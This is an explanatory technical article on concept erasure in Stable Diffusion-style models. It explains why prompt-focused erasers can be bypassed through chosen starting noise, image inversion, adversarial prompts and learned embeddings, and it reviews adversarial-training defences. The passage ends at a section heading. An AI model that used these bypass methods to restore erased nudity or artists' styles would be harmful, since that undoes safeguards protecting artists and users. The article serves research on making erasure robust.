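# Why erasing a concept from a text-to-image model's prompts does not stop attacks that never use the prompt

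## How a text-to-image model turns noise and a prompt into a picture

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Researchers most often study Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and modify. These models learn from very large collections of captioned web images, so they learn to draw things that some people don't want them to draw, such as a living artist's style, a real person's face or sexual content. Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it stops producing one such thing. Developers could instead retrain the model on a cleaned collection, but that is expensive and often makes the pictures worse (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025, *M-ErasureBench*).

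Most erasure methods define success by what the model does when it is prompted for the concept. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these methods text-centric defences in *TINA*. But the prompt is only one of the model's inputs, and it enters the image-generation process at one particular place.

### Noise, latent, pixels

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computing power. The model has two parts, which are trained separately. One part consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers called a latent, and a decoder network, which turns a latent back into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. The compression drops detail that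 the eye barely registers and keeps the objects and their arrangement.

The other part, the denoising network, works only on latents. To train it, developers take the latent z_0 of a training image and mix it with random noise:

z_t = √a_t · z_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here ε is an array of independent random numbers from the normal distribution, t is the step number, and a_t (usually written ᾱ_t in papers) is a fixed schedule that falls from 1 at step 0 to nearly 0 at the last step, T. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) derives the formula by adding a little noise at a time. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption, and predicts ε. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

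Training on this objective stores regularities about how churches look in the network's weights, because they help the network distinguish noise from the church it partly hides. This happens even though nothing in the objective refers specifically to churches or Van Gogh.

To generate a picture, the program starts with a latent made entirely of random numbers, the starting noise z_T. The network predicts the noise in this latent, and a sampling rule uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner one. The process repeats with each new latent, often for tens of steps. The sequence of latents from z_T to the final one, z_0, is called the trajectory. The decoder then converts z_0 into pixels in a single pass. It never receives the prompt, so the prompt can influence the picture only during denoising.

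### How the words get in

A text encoder, itself a neural network, first converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. The denoising network takes these in through cross-attention layers, which sit at several depths among layers that process only the image. Rombach and colleagues' formula for such a layer is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The queries Q come from the image side, one for each location in the internal representation of the current latent. The keys K and values V come from the text side, one of each for every text vector. The layer compares each location's query with every key, divides the scores by the square root of the vector length d, and uses a softmax to turn them into weights that add up to 1. Each location then receives a mixture of the values based on these weights. With a prompt such as "a church on a hill", locations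 where a spire is forming tend to put much weight on the word "church", so the value vector computed from that word makes up much of what they receive.

Three separate weight matrices produce Q, K and V. The prompt passes through only the key and value matrices, which makes them a natural place to change a word's effect, and some erasure methods edit them. The layers that handle edges, textures and the relations between image regions take their input from the latent.

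### Guidance, and what happens when the prompt is empty

A network trained this way follows its prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) developed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, they replace the captions of some randomly chosen examples with a fixed placeholder. In text-to-image models, the placeholder is usually an empty string, called the empty prompt or null text. The same network thus learns to predict noise both with a caption and without one.

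At each step of generation the program then runs the network twice on the same latent, once with the prompt and once with the empty prompt, and combines the results:

ε = ε_empty + w · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

The number w is the guidance weight. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the rule returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. (Ho and Salimans define w as one less than the value used here.) A weight of 7.5 is a common choice for Stable Diffusion. Guidance makes the images less varied but improves them substantially. When Rombach and colleagues applied it with a weight of only 1.5, their model's FID, a measure of how far generated images as a group lie from real ones, fell from 23.3 to 12.6.

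If the prompt is empty, ε_prompt and ε_empty are the same prediction. The bracket is then zero, so there is nothing to amplify and ε = ε_empty for any value of w.

What remains is easier to see in terms of probability. Write x for a noisy latent and c for the text. Bayes' rule gives p(x|c) = p(x) · p(c|x) / p(c). Taking logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to x, removes p(c), because it does not depend on x:

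∇ log p(x|c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c|x)

A gradient here is the direction in which a small change to the latent raises the probability fastest. The left side is therefore the direction towards pictures that fit the text. The first term on the right points towards latents that look like noisy versions of real pictures, whatever they depict. The second term points towards latents that this caption would suit better. A noise prediction estimates such a gradient, up to a negative scale factor. So ε_empty estimates the first term, the bracket in the guidance rule estimates the second, and w multiplies only the second.

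"Images in general" includes images of churches. In the training data, p(x) is the sum of p(c) · p(x|c) over all captions, so photographs of churches contribute to it in proportion to how common they are, even when no caption is present. An erasure method that trains the model only on prompts that name churches sets a target for the model's output under those prompts, but not for p(x).

Erasing a concept may change p(x), because the same weights compute both terms of the decomposition and an edit aimed at one can disturb the other. Even an empty prompt goes through the cross-attention layers, since the text encoder produces vectors for an empty string and these pass through the same key and value matrices that an erasure method may have altered. Ho and Salimans also caution that the difference between two learned predictions is not in general the gradient of any classifier. The decomposition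 is exact for ideal probabilities and a good guide for a real network, but what a particular erased model does with an empty prompt has to be tested.

### A sampler without dice

Early diffusion samplers added a little fresh noise after every step, so that one and the same z_T could end in many different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the fresh noise is optional. Their sampler, DDIM, uses a network trained in the ordinary way and leaves the dice out. Let s be the next, less noisy step after t. DDIM first estimates the clean latent,

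ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε) / √a_t

and then mixes the same predicted noise back in at the lower level that belongs to step s:

z_s = √a_s · ẑ_0 + √(1 − a_s) · ε

Suppose a latent were a single number, with a_t = 0.36, a_s = 0.64 (a far bigger jump than real schedules make) and z_t = 1.0, and the network predicts ε = 0.5. The estimated clean value is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.0, and the next latent is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Repeating the step with the same inputs gives the same result.

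With the model, prompt, guidance weight and number of steps fixed, DDIM is thus a deterministic map from starting noise to image. Song and colleagues also found that images generated from the same starting noise with 20 steps and with 1,000 often differed only in minor details. They concluded that z_T alone is an informative encoding of the image. The program ordinarily draws z_T at random, but a person who can set z_T can choose what it encodes.

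### Running the sampler backwards

Inversion is the attempt to go from an existing image to a starting noise that reproduces it. On paper this only requires solving the DDIM step for z_t:

z_t = √(a_t/a_s) · z_s + [√(1 − a_t) − √(a_t(1 − a_s)/a_s)] · ε(z_t)

The last symbol is a problem because the network has to predict the noise at z_t, and z_t is what we are trying to compute. Standard DDIM inversion instead uses the prediction at z_s, the latent it already has, on the assumption that neighbouring latents receive similar predictions. In the toy example, the two coefficients are 0.75 and 0.35, and the correct prediction of 0.5 gives back 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the network predicts 0.6 at 1.1, the result is 1.035. The next step starts from that wrong number, and the errors build up.

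Smaller steps make the regenerated image more accurate. When Song and colleagues encoded and then regenerated small photographs, the mean squared error fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0001 with 1,000, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. But an accurate copy does not show that inversion recovered the right starting noise. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, generated images from known noise, inverted them, and compared the recovered noise with the original. For pictures of churches, standard inversion recovered the noise with a mean squared error of 0.71, while guessing zero everywhere would have given about 1. Most of the error arose in the first few inversion steps, next to the clean image, and using 1,000 steps did not eliminate it.

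In Zeng and colleagues' tests on faces, methods that solve each step by repeated substitution reproduced the pictures with an error more than a thousand times smaller than standard inversion did, yet the noise they recovered was further from the true noise (0.88 against 0.80). Different starting noises can evidently produce nearly the same image, so an accurate copy does not show that a method has found the original noise. The tests used small models that take no text and operate directly on pixels, so the numbers do not carry over to Stable Diffusion, but inverting Stable Diffusion involves the same circularity.

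Editing software often inverts a photograph with guidance scale w = 1 and then generates with w = 7.5, as in *Enhancing Text-to-Image Editing via Hybrid Mask-Informed Fusion* (2024). This change in guidance also prevents generation from retracing the inversion steps. Null-text inversion corrects the mismatch by adjusting the vectors of the empty prompt at every step until the two paths agree. If the prompt is empty during both inversion and generation, w has no effect and the mismatch cannot arise. The approximation error remains, and the inversion attack of Xiang and colleagues includes an optimisation step to correct it.

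### What a user can set

Seen from outside, then, the model has three inputs that somebody can control.

The text condition does not have to consist of words. A learned embedding is a vector optimised from a few example images and fed to the model in place of a word. It enters through the same cross-attention layers as words do. Hobbyists use such embeddings to generate pictures of their own dog or in their own drawing style.

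The second is the starting noise. A website may let users pick a seed number, which selects a random draw but doesn't let them control what it encodes. Software on a user's own computer accepts any array as z_T, including one obtained by inverting a photograph.

A program that runs the sampler can also control the intermediate latents. It can stop between two steps, change the latent and continue, or it can start partway through with a latent that did not come from pure noise.

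Ordinary image editing exposes the last two. Weng and colleagues describe latent inversion as widely used in editing pipelines, where software recovers the noise behind a photograph and regenerates the picture with changes. An older technique, SDEdit, adds a moderate amount of noise to an image and lets the model denoise it from there, which amounts to supplying an intermediate latent. Inpainting, which fills in a masked region, can work by overwriting everything outside the mask at each step with a suitably noised copy of the original. Rombach and colleagues note that diffusion models with no text condition can readily do this. A company that offers these functions may not give customers direct access to the latents, but a customer who uploads a picture still influences them without using the prompt.

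### Two ways of counting failures

Researchers measure how well an erasure holds by generating many images and counting those in which the concept appears. The attack success rate is the share of attacked outputs in which a classifier detects the erased concept. *To Generate or Not?* (2023) studies adversarial prompts, which are text optimised to make a model produce a concept that has been erased from it. In this study, the attack adds a few words or word fragments to the front of the original prompt. The study detected concepts with a standard object-recognition network and a second network, fine-tuned on paintings, that chooses among 129 styles.

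The attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the counting rule, even for the same pictures. For one model with Van Gogh's style erased, the attack succeeded on 32% of 50 prompts if the classifier had to rank Van Gogh first, and on 76% if Van Gogh only had to be among its top three guesses. The researchers introduced the looser rule because they thought the strict one was too restrictive, which is a judgement about what counts as a Van Gogh. Without any attack, the figures were 2% and 16%, and a model with churches erased still produced them for 14% of plain prompts. The study's attack success rates include such failures, so they show the attack's effect only after the rate without an attack is subtracted.

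Weng and colleagues report a concept reproduction rate, the share of outputs in which the object detector GroundingDINO finds the erased concept. They tested ten everyday categories, such as airplanes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nothing erased scored 96.1% on plain prompts, so the baseline for judging an erasure is 96.1% rather than 100%.

Lower is better for the defender on both measures. The same is true of the "erasure success rate" in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), despite its name, because the survey's formula counts the images that still contain the concept. Both measures also depend on an automatic classifier, which has its own blind spots and thresholds. A classifier that counts an image only when "church" is its top label can miss a small church in one corner that a detector would find, so a 30% from one study and a 30% from another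 may not mean that the two models produce the concept equally often. And since the classifier is given only the finished picture, a church that the model generated from its own weights counts the same as one that came from an uploaded photograph.

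## The first erasure methods: ESD, UCE and what they train the model to do

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that checked each finished image for sexual content, but the code was public, so users could switch the filter off. For version 2.0, the developers retrained the model on filtered images, which took 150,000 hours of GPU time and only partly worked. On 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gave these figures as reasons to look for a method that needed less computation and that users could not switch off. Its method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), fine-tunes the finished model for 1,000 small steps. It needs no training images, only a short text that names the concept.

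### The ESD training target

The derivation of ESD begins with the whole distribution of images:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c|x)^η

Here P_old(c|x) is the original model's probability that the caption c fits the image x, and η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. If c is "church", images that look like churches lose probability and all others gain. Taking logarithms and gradients, and applying Bayes' rule to P_old(c|x), gives

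∇ log P_new(x) = ∇ log P_old(x) − η · (∇ log P_old(x|c) − ∇ log P_old(x))

Each gradient corresponds to a noise prediction, so the right side becomes a target that the original model can compute by itself:

target = ε_empty − η · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

This looks like classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed.

The first formula in the derivation describes P_new(x), the distribution of images with no caption. In the last step, however, Gandikota and colleagues give the new model the concept's prompt, c, and train it to reach the target when it receives that prompt. The left side of their training rule is ε_new(x_t, c, t), the new model's prediction given a noisy latent x_t, the prompt c and a step number t.

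Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that learns. At each step, the learning copy generates part of an image for the prompt "church" and stops at some noise level. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that half-finished latent twice, once with the prompt "church" and once with the empty prompt, and the program combines the two predictions into a target. Training then adjusts the learning copy so that its prediction for "church" moves closer to the target. The loss does not include the learning copy's prediction for the empty prompt, so training neither pushes that prediction away from churches nor holds it where it was.

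An illustration with invented numbers shows what this does to generation. Suppose the noise prediction at some step were a single number, with ε_empty = 0.2 and ε_prompt = 0.8 for the prompt "church". Let η = 1 and let the guidance weight w be 7.5. Before erasure, the guided prediction is

0.2 + 7.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.7

The ESD target for the prompt is 0.2 − 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4. If training reaches that target exactly and changes nothing else, the guided prediction becomes

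0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −4.3

The original model would have given the same −4.3 with a guidance weight of −7.5, so the word "church" now steers the image away from churches as strongly as it used to steer towards them. With an empty prompt, the prediction is still 0.2 after erasure.

### What ESD changes, and how far the change spreads

Gandikota and colleagues offer two versions of ESD, which have the same target but change different weights. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the network. They recommend it for artistic styles because it mostly affects prompts that mention the artist. ESD-u changes the rest of the denoising network and leaves cross-attention alone. They reason that these other layers help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car", so changing them should remove a concept whatever the prompt says.

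ESD-u generalises further than ESD-x to prompts other than the one erased. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with both versions at η = 3 and tested them on prompts that do not mention it openly. For prompts in the sexual content category, automatic classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images, 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u. So training a model on one prompt can change its output for others, even when they share no words with it. ESD-x also generalises somewhat. When the researchers erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", the number of towers in 100 images for prompts that named the Eiffel Tower fell from 79 to an average of 38.

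ESD-u erased some objects much better than others. For each of ten object classes, Gandikota and colleagues trained a separate model and generated 500 images with a prompt such as "an image of a church". On average, the share of images that a standard classifier assigned to the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. For churches it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because training had sometimes removed the crosses but left the buildings. Erasing one class also lowered the classifier's accuracy on images of the other nine, from 78.2% to 63.2% on average.

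A larger η removes more of the concept and does more damage elsewhere. With nudity erased at η = 1, the model produced 83% fewer flagged images and lost 7% of its accuracy on ordinary objects. At η = 10 the figures were 92% and 34%.

The abstract of the ESD paper claims that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Users can't defeat it by switching off a filter, as they did before, because an erased model has no separate filter. But a user who has the weights can also choose the starting noise and leave the prompt empty, and every test in the paper uses a text prompt.

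### UCE edits the matrices directly

An overlapping group of researchers soon found a way to erase concepts without gradual training. Their method, UCE, introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), changes only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. It treats each matrix W as a lookup table from text vectors to outputs and rewrites a few of the table's entries.

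The editor supplies a set E of concepts to change and a set P of concepts to preserve. Each concept to change comes with a replacement. "Kelly McKernan", the name of a living artist, might get the replacement "art". Let c_i be the text vector of a concept in E, and let v_i* be the output that the old matrix gives for its replacement. UCE looks for the matrix W that minimises

Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

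The first sum is small when the artist's name produces the output that used to belong to "art". The second is small when the preserved concepts produce the same output as before. Both sums are quadratic in W, so the minimum lies where the derivative is zero, and solving for W gives

W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The program applies this formula once to each matrix, which takes less than a minute in total. The second bracket must be invertible, and it is not if the listed concepts do not span the text space. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which describes a newer eraser built on UCE, includes a third term in the objective that guarantees the inverse exists.

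This calculation uses no images. UCE defines a concept entirely by its text vector, so it fits the label "text-centric" best of all the methods in this section.

For sensitive content, Gandikota and colleagues use a variant they call moderation, which replaces the concept with the empty prompt. Moderating "church" would give the word roughly the same keys and values as the empty prompt. In the illustration above, ε_prompt would move from 0.8 towards 0.2, the guidance difference would shrink towards zero, and the guided prediction would approach 0.2, the prediction for no prompt. ESD pushes the image away from churches when the prompt contains the word. Moderation instead removes the word's effect, so the model draws whatever it would have drawn without it, which can include a church.

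UCE did better than ESD-u on direct prompts. In the same test on ten object classes, the average share of images showing the erased class fell to 2.6%, and for churches it fell to 8.4%. The only exception was garbage trucks, which still appeared in 14.8% of images, against 10.4% for ESD-u. Average accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%, although it fell from 79.6% to 76.1% when chain saws were erased. UCE could also remove 100 artists from one model with little loss of image quality, but quality dropped sharply at 500.

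Although UCE did better than ESD-u on prompts that name the concept, it did worse on prompts that do not openly mention it. On the latter, UCE reduced the number of images flagged for nudity by 49%, and ESD-u reduced it by 64%. UCE's result was close to that of ESD-x, which Gandikota and colleagues attribute to both methods editing only cross-attention. (One passage of the UCE paper mistakenly says that ESD-u trains only the cross-attention layers, but a later passage correctly says this of ESD-x.)

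### Churches without the word "church"

The same argument applies to whole images. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of random starting noises lead the original model to a picture of a church when the prompt is empty. Someone then edits the model so that its predictions change only for the prompt "church". Its predictions for the empty prompt stay the same, so with a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, the same 2% of starting noises still lead to churches.

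A user who draws the noise at random will see a church about once in 50 pictures. An attacker who chooses the noise needs only one suitable z_T, which will give the same church every time. One way to look for such a z_T is to invert a photograph, although random sampling might never produce the noise found this way.

The formula from which ESD starts would have lowered churches' 2% share of unconditional images. Suppose that P_old(c|x) is 0.9 for every picture of a church and 0.01 for every other picture, and let η = 1. Dividing each group's share by its value of P_old(c|x) gives churches a weight of 0.02 / 0.9, or about 0.022, and everything else a weight of 0.98 / 0.01, or 98. Churches would then make up about 0.02% of unconditional images. The formula would thus make churches themselves less likely, whereas the training rule that ESD actually uses only blocks the guidance that one prompt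 provides.

Real edits are less confined to one prompt than the imagined one. ESD-u changes layers that run whatever the prompt is. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh, aspects of his style also disappeared from images in other artists' styles. ESD-x and UCE change layers that also process the empty prompt.

A small example shows how editing one word can also change the output for the empty prompt. Suppose text vectors have two components, with "church" at (1, 0) and "tree" at (0, 1), and the value matrix is a single row, (0.9, 0.3). The matrix gives 0.9 for "church" and 0.3 for "tree". If UCE moves "church" to 0.5 and preserves "tree", the formula returns the row (0.5, 0.3). If the empty prompt has the vector (0.1, 0.8), its output falls from 0.33 to 0.29, even though it was on neither the edit list nor the preserve list.

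So erasure may well shift unconditional images, and the share of churches among them could fall or rise. But neither ESD's nor UCE's objective requires it to fall, and a preservation term could even keep it from changing. If an editor added the empty prompt to UCE's preserved set to protect image quality, the formula would keep that prompt's keys and values close to the original ones, which allowed the model to generate churches.

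Training the empty prompt directly would be risky. The guidance rule uses ε_empty at every step of every image, so changing it can also affect unrelated pictures, such as those of dogs and teapots. Leaving ε_empty alone makes sense if the goal is to stop an artist's name from producing imitations on an ordinary website, where users type prompts and the server samples the noise. But people go wrong when they take success at that task as evidence that the model can no longer imitate the artist.

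### Other ways of breaking the link

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method, usually abbreviated AC, at about the same time as ESD, in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The user picks a broader anchor concept to replace the unwanted one, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a cat that became famous online. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the old model's images for "cat" and the new model's images for "Grumpy Cat". The version that worked best adds noise to a generated picture of an ordinary cat and trains the network to make the same prediction for "a photo of a Grumpy Cat" as for "a photo of a cat".

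The procedure targets how the model responds to certain text. Kumari and colleagues say this explicitly, and they are more careful than the ESD paper about its implications. They report that a model with Van Gogh erased still generated *The Starry Night* when prompted with the painting's title. They also say that someone with the weights can train an erased concept back in, and that they cannot rule out an optimised prompt that recovers it.

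The *Starry Night* failure may be related to the images used in training. In the standard version of AC, all the noisy latents come from pictures of the anchor, so when Van Gogh is the target, the network trains on generic paintings. Kumari and colleagues also tried using pictures of the target itself, which removed some famous paintings that the standard version had missed but worked slightly less well on particular objects and characters. The training latents thus affect what the method erases, even when the prompts are similar.

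*Forget-Me-Not* (FMN; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains the network to reduce the attention weights on the concept's words. It adds noise to a few reference images of the concept and runs the network on them with a prompt that names the concept. At each cross-attention layer, the training minimizes the sum of the squared weights that image locations put on those words. This takes about 30 seconds for some concepts. An empty prompt contains none of the concept's words, so there are no weights for this loss to reduce.

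Zhang and colleagues define forgetting as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", a definition they chose to preserve as much of the model's general ability as possible. But they judge a simpler method by a stricter standard, under which cutting a concept off from its name isn't enough. They argue that deleting a concept's word from the model's vocabulary doesn't make the model forget the concept, because somebody could still recover it with a learned embedding.

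*MACE* (mass concept erasure, 2024) combines the approaches of UCE and FMN. A text encoder lets words influence one another, so in "a church on a hill" the vector for "hill" also carries traces of the church. *MACE* first removes these traces with a closed-form edit of the key and value matrices. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) writes this edit in the same form as UCE's, with one sum that moves target vectors to substitutes and another that preserves the rest. For each concept, *MACE* then adds a small correction to the same matrices, trained on eight generated images, that suppresses attention to the concept's own words. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), the method can erase up to 100 concepts at once but requires a lot of computation. That study uses UCE rather than *MACE* as a baseline, partly because UCE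 needs no retraining.

### How well "text-centric" fits

These methods date from 2023 to 2025 but are still relevant. In 2026, Xiang and colleagues attacked twelve erasers, nine of which appear in the table below. The other three include adversarial prompts or embeddings in their design.

| Method | Weights changed | Condition under which it is trained or edited |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | ESD-x: cross-attention layers. ESD-u: the rest of the denoising network | The concept's prompt, with half-finished images that the model makes for it |
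| AC | Cross-attention keys and values, the text embedding, or the whole denoising network | Prompts naming the concept, with noised images of the anchor |
| FMN | Cross-attention layers | Prompts naming the concept, with noised reference images of it |
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | The concept's text vectors, with no images |
| MACE | Cross-attention keys and values, plus a small correction for each concept | The concept's text vectors, then its prompt with eight generated images |
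| SPM | Small one-dimensional adapters | The concept's prompt, if it follows the general formula for fine-tuned erasers |
| SalUn | The weights with the most influence on the concept | The concept's prompt, if it follows the same formula |
| Scissorhands | General unlearning framework, a label that implies no particular layers | The label implies no particular prompt |
| EraseDiff | General unlearning framework, as above | As above |

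The general formula in the SPM and SalUn rows comes from *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It trains the new model to predict, for the concept's prompt, what the old model predicts for a substitute prompt. The survey lists both methods among those that fine-tune the denoising network, but it gives each only a sentence, which is weak evidence for the exact loss either uses.

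The term "text-centric" fits the first five methods' losses (the table's right-hand column) better than the weights they change (the middle column). ESD-u changes no cross-attention weights, and AC can change the entire denoising network, but both losses concern what the model predicts when a prompt names the concept. Although the ESD-u results suggest that changing deeper layers may make an erasure spread further, doing so doesn't add the empty prompt to the loss.

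The label fits the last three methods, SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff, least well. Xiang and colleagues class them as general unlearning frameworks that researchers then proposed for erasing concepts, and say only that "most" erasers work by cutting the link between text and image. Machine unlearning usually starts from a set of training examples and tries to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on them. Its methods need not involve text. SalUn, for example, also works on image classifiers, which have no prompt.

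A method that starts from images rather than words may still be text-centric, because a text-to-image model normally sees each training image with a caption. If the examples to forget are pictures of churches captioned "church", the loss may cover only predictions under those captions, and the argument about the empty prompt would apply as it does to ESD. If the method also trains on the same pictures with an empty caption, its loss covers unconditional generation too. To tell whether any of these three methods is text-centric, we would need to know which captions its forgetting loss used, not just that it came from general unlearning.

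## Defences trained against adversarial prompts

Neither ESD's loss nor UCE's formula specifies what the model should do with text that its editor never listed. Without changing the erased model's weights, researchers soon searched for a prompt that makes it predict the same noise as the original model does for "church". The prompt need not contain the word "church" or make sense to a reader.

Three attacks of this type differ mainly in what the attacker needs. Prompting4Debugging (P4D) uses a second, unerased model to guide the search. UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack from *To Generate or Not?*, needs no second model because a diffusion model can act as a classifier. It predicts the noise in a picture of a church more accurately when the text matches the picture. Both attacks are white-box, which Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) call their main weakness in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure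 of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Ring-A-Bell needs no access to the erased model. It compares prompts with and without the concept to work out how a text encoder represents it, then looks for other text with a similar representation.

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) explains why UCE and FMN should be easy to get around in this way. Both methods change only the matrices that process text, so they block particular wordings. A model with "car" erased may still draw jeeps, because the edit doesn't link the word "jeep" to cars.

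### Learned embeddings

An attacker doesn't have to use words. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) fed erased models a learned embedding for each missing concept. This attack, usually called CCE, recovered concepts from all seven erasers they tested, including ESD, FMN, AC and UCE.

Across ten object classes, a standard classifier assigned an average of 0.2% of ESD's images and 2.9% of UCE's to the erased class when the prompts were plain. With learned embeddings, the averages rose to 60.1% for ESD and 59.4% for UCE, compared with 77.9% for the original model with plain prompts. The ESD model in this test drew churches for only 0.8% of plain prompts, compared with 54.2% in the ESD paper, yet it drew them 87.4% of the time with the learned embedding. Poor erasure therefore doesn't explain the result. The attack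 did not work in every case. Against FMN, it recovered parachutes in 93.4% of images but churches in none.

Pham and colleagues concluded that the erasers were probably doing a kind of input filtering. They think the concept stays in the model and can still be reached through other embeddings.

The embedding is learned from pictures of churches, so the attack may supply some of what it appears to recover. Pham and colleagues tested this in two ways. They learned embeddings for concepts that probably appeared often in Stable Diffusion's training data and for others that probably did not appear in it. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the training data for one of them. In both tests, learned embeddings worked significantly worse for concepts that were poorly represented in the training data.

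However, "worse" can still include some success. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that the technique can represent objects a model never saw in training, which is close to the opposite of Pham and colleagues' reading. The size of the embedding supports Pham and colleagues. They generated 500 images of each object from one word vector, which holds only a few hundred numbers, so most of the detail in those churches must have come from the network. But the checks don't show how much of the 60% depends on knowledge specific to the erased concept. A network that can draw towers, stone walls and pointed windows may need only a little extra information to draw a church.

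### Erasing what the search finds

Defenders responded by running the search themselves. Their methods adapt adversarial training, which researchers first developed to make image classifiers harder to fool. The training alternates between two steps: find text that revives the concept in the current model, then change the model so that this text no longer works. In symbols, the defender looks for weights θ that minimise

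L(θ, c*), where c* is the text in a set S that best revives the concept in the model with weights θ

L is an erasure loss such as ESD's, and S contains the texts that the search may try.

RECE, the method of Gong and colleagues, adds this search to UCE. After UCE has edited the key and value matrices, RECE looks for a vector c′ that gives roughly the same outputs in the edited matrices as the concept's vector c gave in the old ones. This has an exact solution:

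c′ = (λI + Σ W_newᵀ W_new)⁻¹ (Σ W_newᵀ W_old) c

The sums run over all the key and value matrices, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on long vectors. RECE then erases c′ with UCE's formula and repeats the process.

In the earlier example, UCE lowered the output for "church" from 0.9 to 0.5 by changing the value matrix from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.3). With a negligible length penalty, the shortest vector that restores 0.9 is about (1.32, 0.79). If RECE then requires this vector to give 0.5 as well, while "tree" keeps its 0.3, the matrix becomes about (0.20, 0.3). The shortest vector that restores 0.9 is now (1.38, 2.09), which is two and a half times as long as the vector for "church". So in this example the second round pushes the vector that restores 0.9 further from ordinary words but does not eliminate it. The output for the empty prompt also falls again, from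 0.29 to 0.26.

A real c′ has to suit many matrices at once, so a perfect match may not exist. Even so, when Gong and colleagues erased the derived vectors without the length penalty, the model became worse at drawing unrelated things. With the penalty, RECE takes about three seconds, and a nudity detector made 66 detections on the 4,703 test prompts, compared with 186 for UCE and 646 for the original model.

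*Receler* keeps the original weights unchanged and inserts a small module after each cross-attention layer. Together, the modules are 0.37% of the size of the denoising network. Huang and colleagues alternate between training the modules towards ESD's target and optimising vectors, attached to the concept's name, to bring the concept back. A further loss term discourages the modules from changing parts of the image where attention to the concept's words is low.

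*Receler* comes closest of these defences to acting on the image itself, because its modules receive image features and run even when the prompt is empty. But Huang and colleagues train the modules with prompts that contain the concept's name, so the training never covers cases where the concept, such as a church, forms without its name in the prompt.

### AdvUnlearn and the untouched image network

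To develop AdvUnlearn, Zhang and colleagues first combined ESD's loss with adversarial prompts and trained the denoising network, as ESD does. This reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success on nudity from 73.24% to 43.48%, but it made unrelated pictures much worse. FID, where lower is better, rose from 18.18 to 26.48, compared with 16.70 for the original model. They then added a term that keeps the model's predictions for 243 harmless prompts close to the original ones. FID fell to 19.88, but the attack's success rose to 64.79%, undoing most of the earlier reduction.

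They got a better result by training the text encoder instead. The attack's success rate fell to 21.13%, with an FID of 19.34, and the paper uses this version from then on. Another comparison suggests that the choice of component matters a great deal. When the researchers applied ESD's ordinary loss to the text encoder, with no adversarial search, the attack succeeded only 3.52% of the time, but the model was hardly usable, with an FID of 59.10. Every prompt passes through the text encoder, so changing it affects every prompt-based attack.

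The standard version of AdvUnlearn therefore leaves the denoising network unchanged. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since people can use the hardened encoder in other models. The encoder reduced the attack's success rate from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen, a less similar model.

AdvUnlearn does not change any weights in the denoising network, so that network can still draw a church. Putting the original text encoder back restores the original model. If the prompt is empty, the defence can affect the picture only by changing the vectors that the encoder produces for an empty string.

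### Searching more widely

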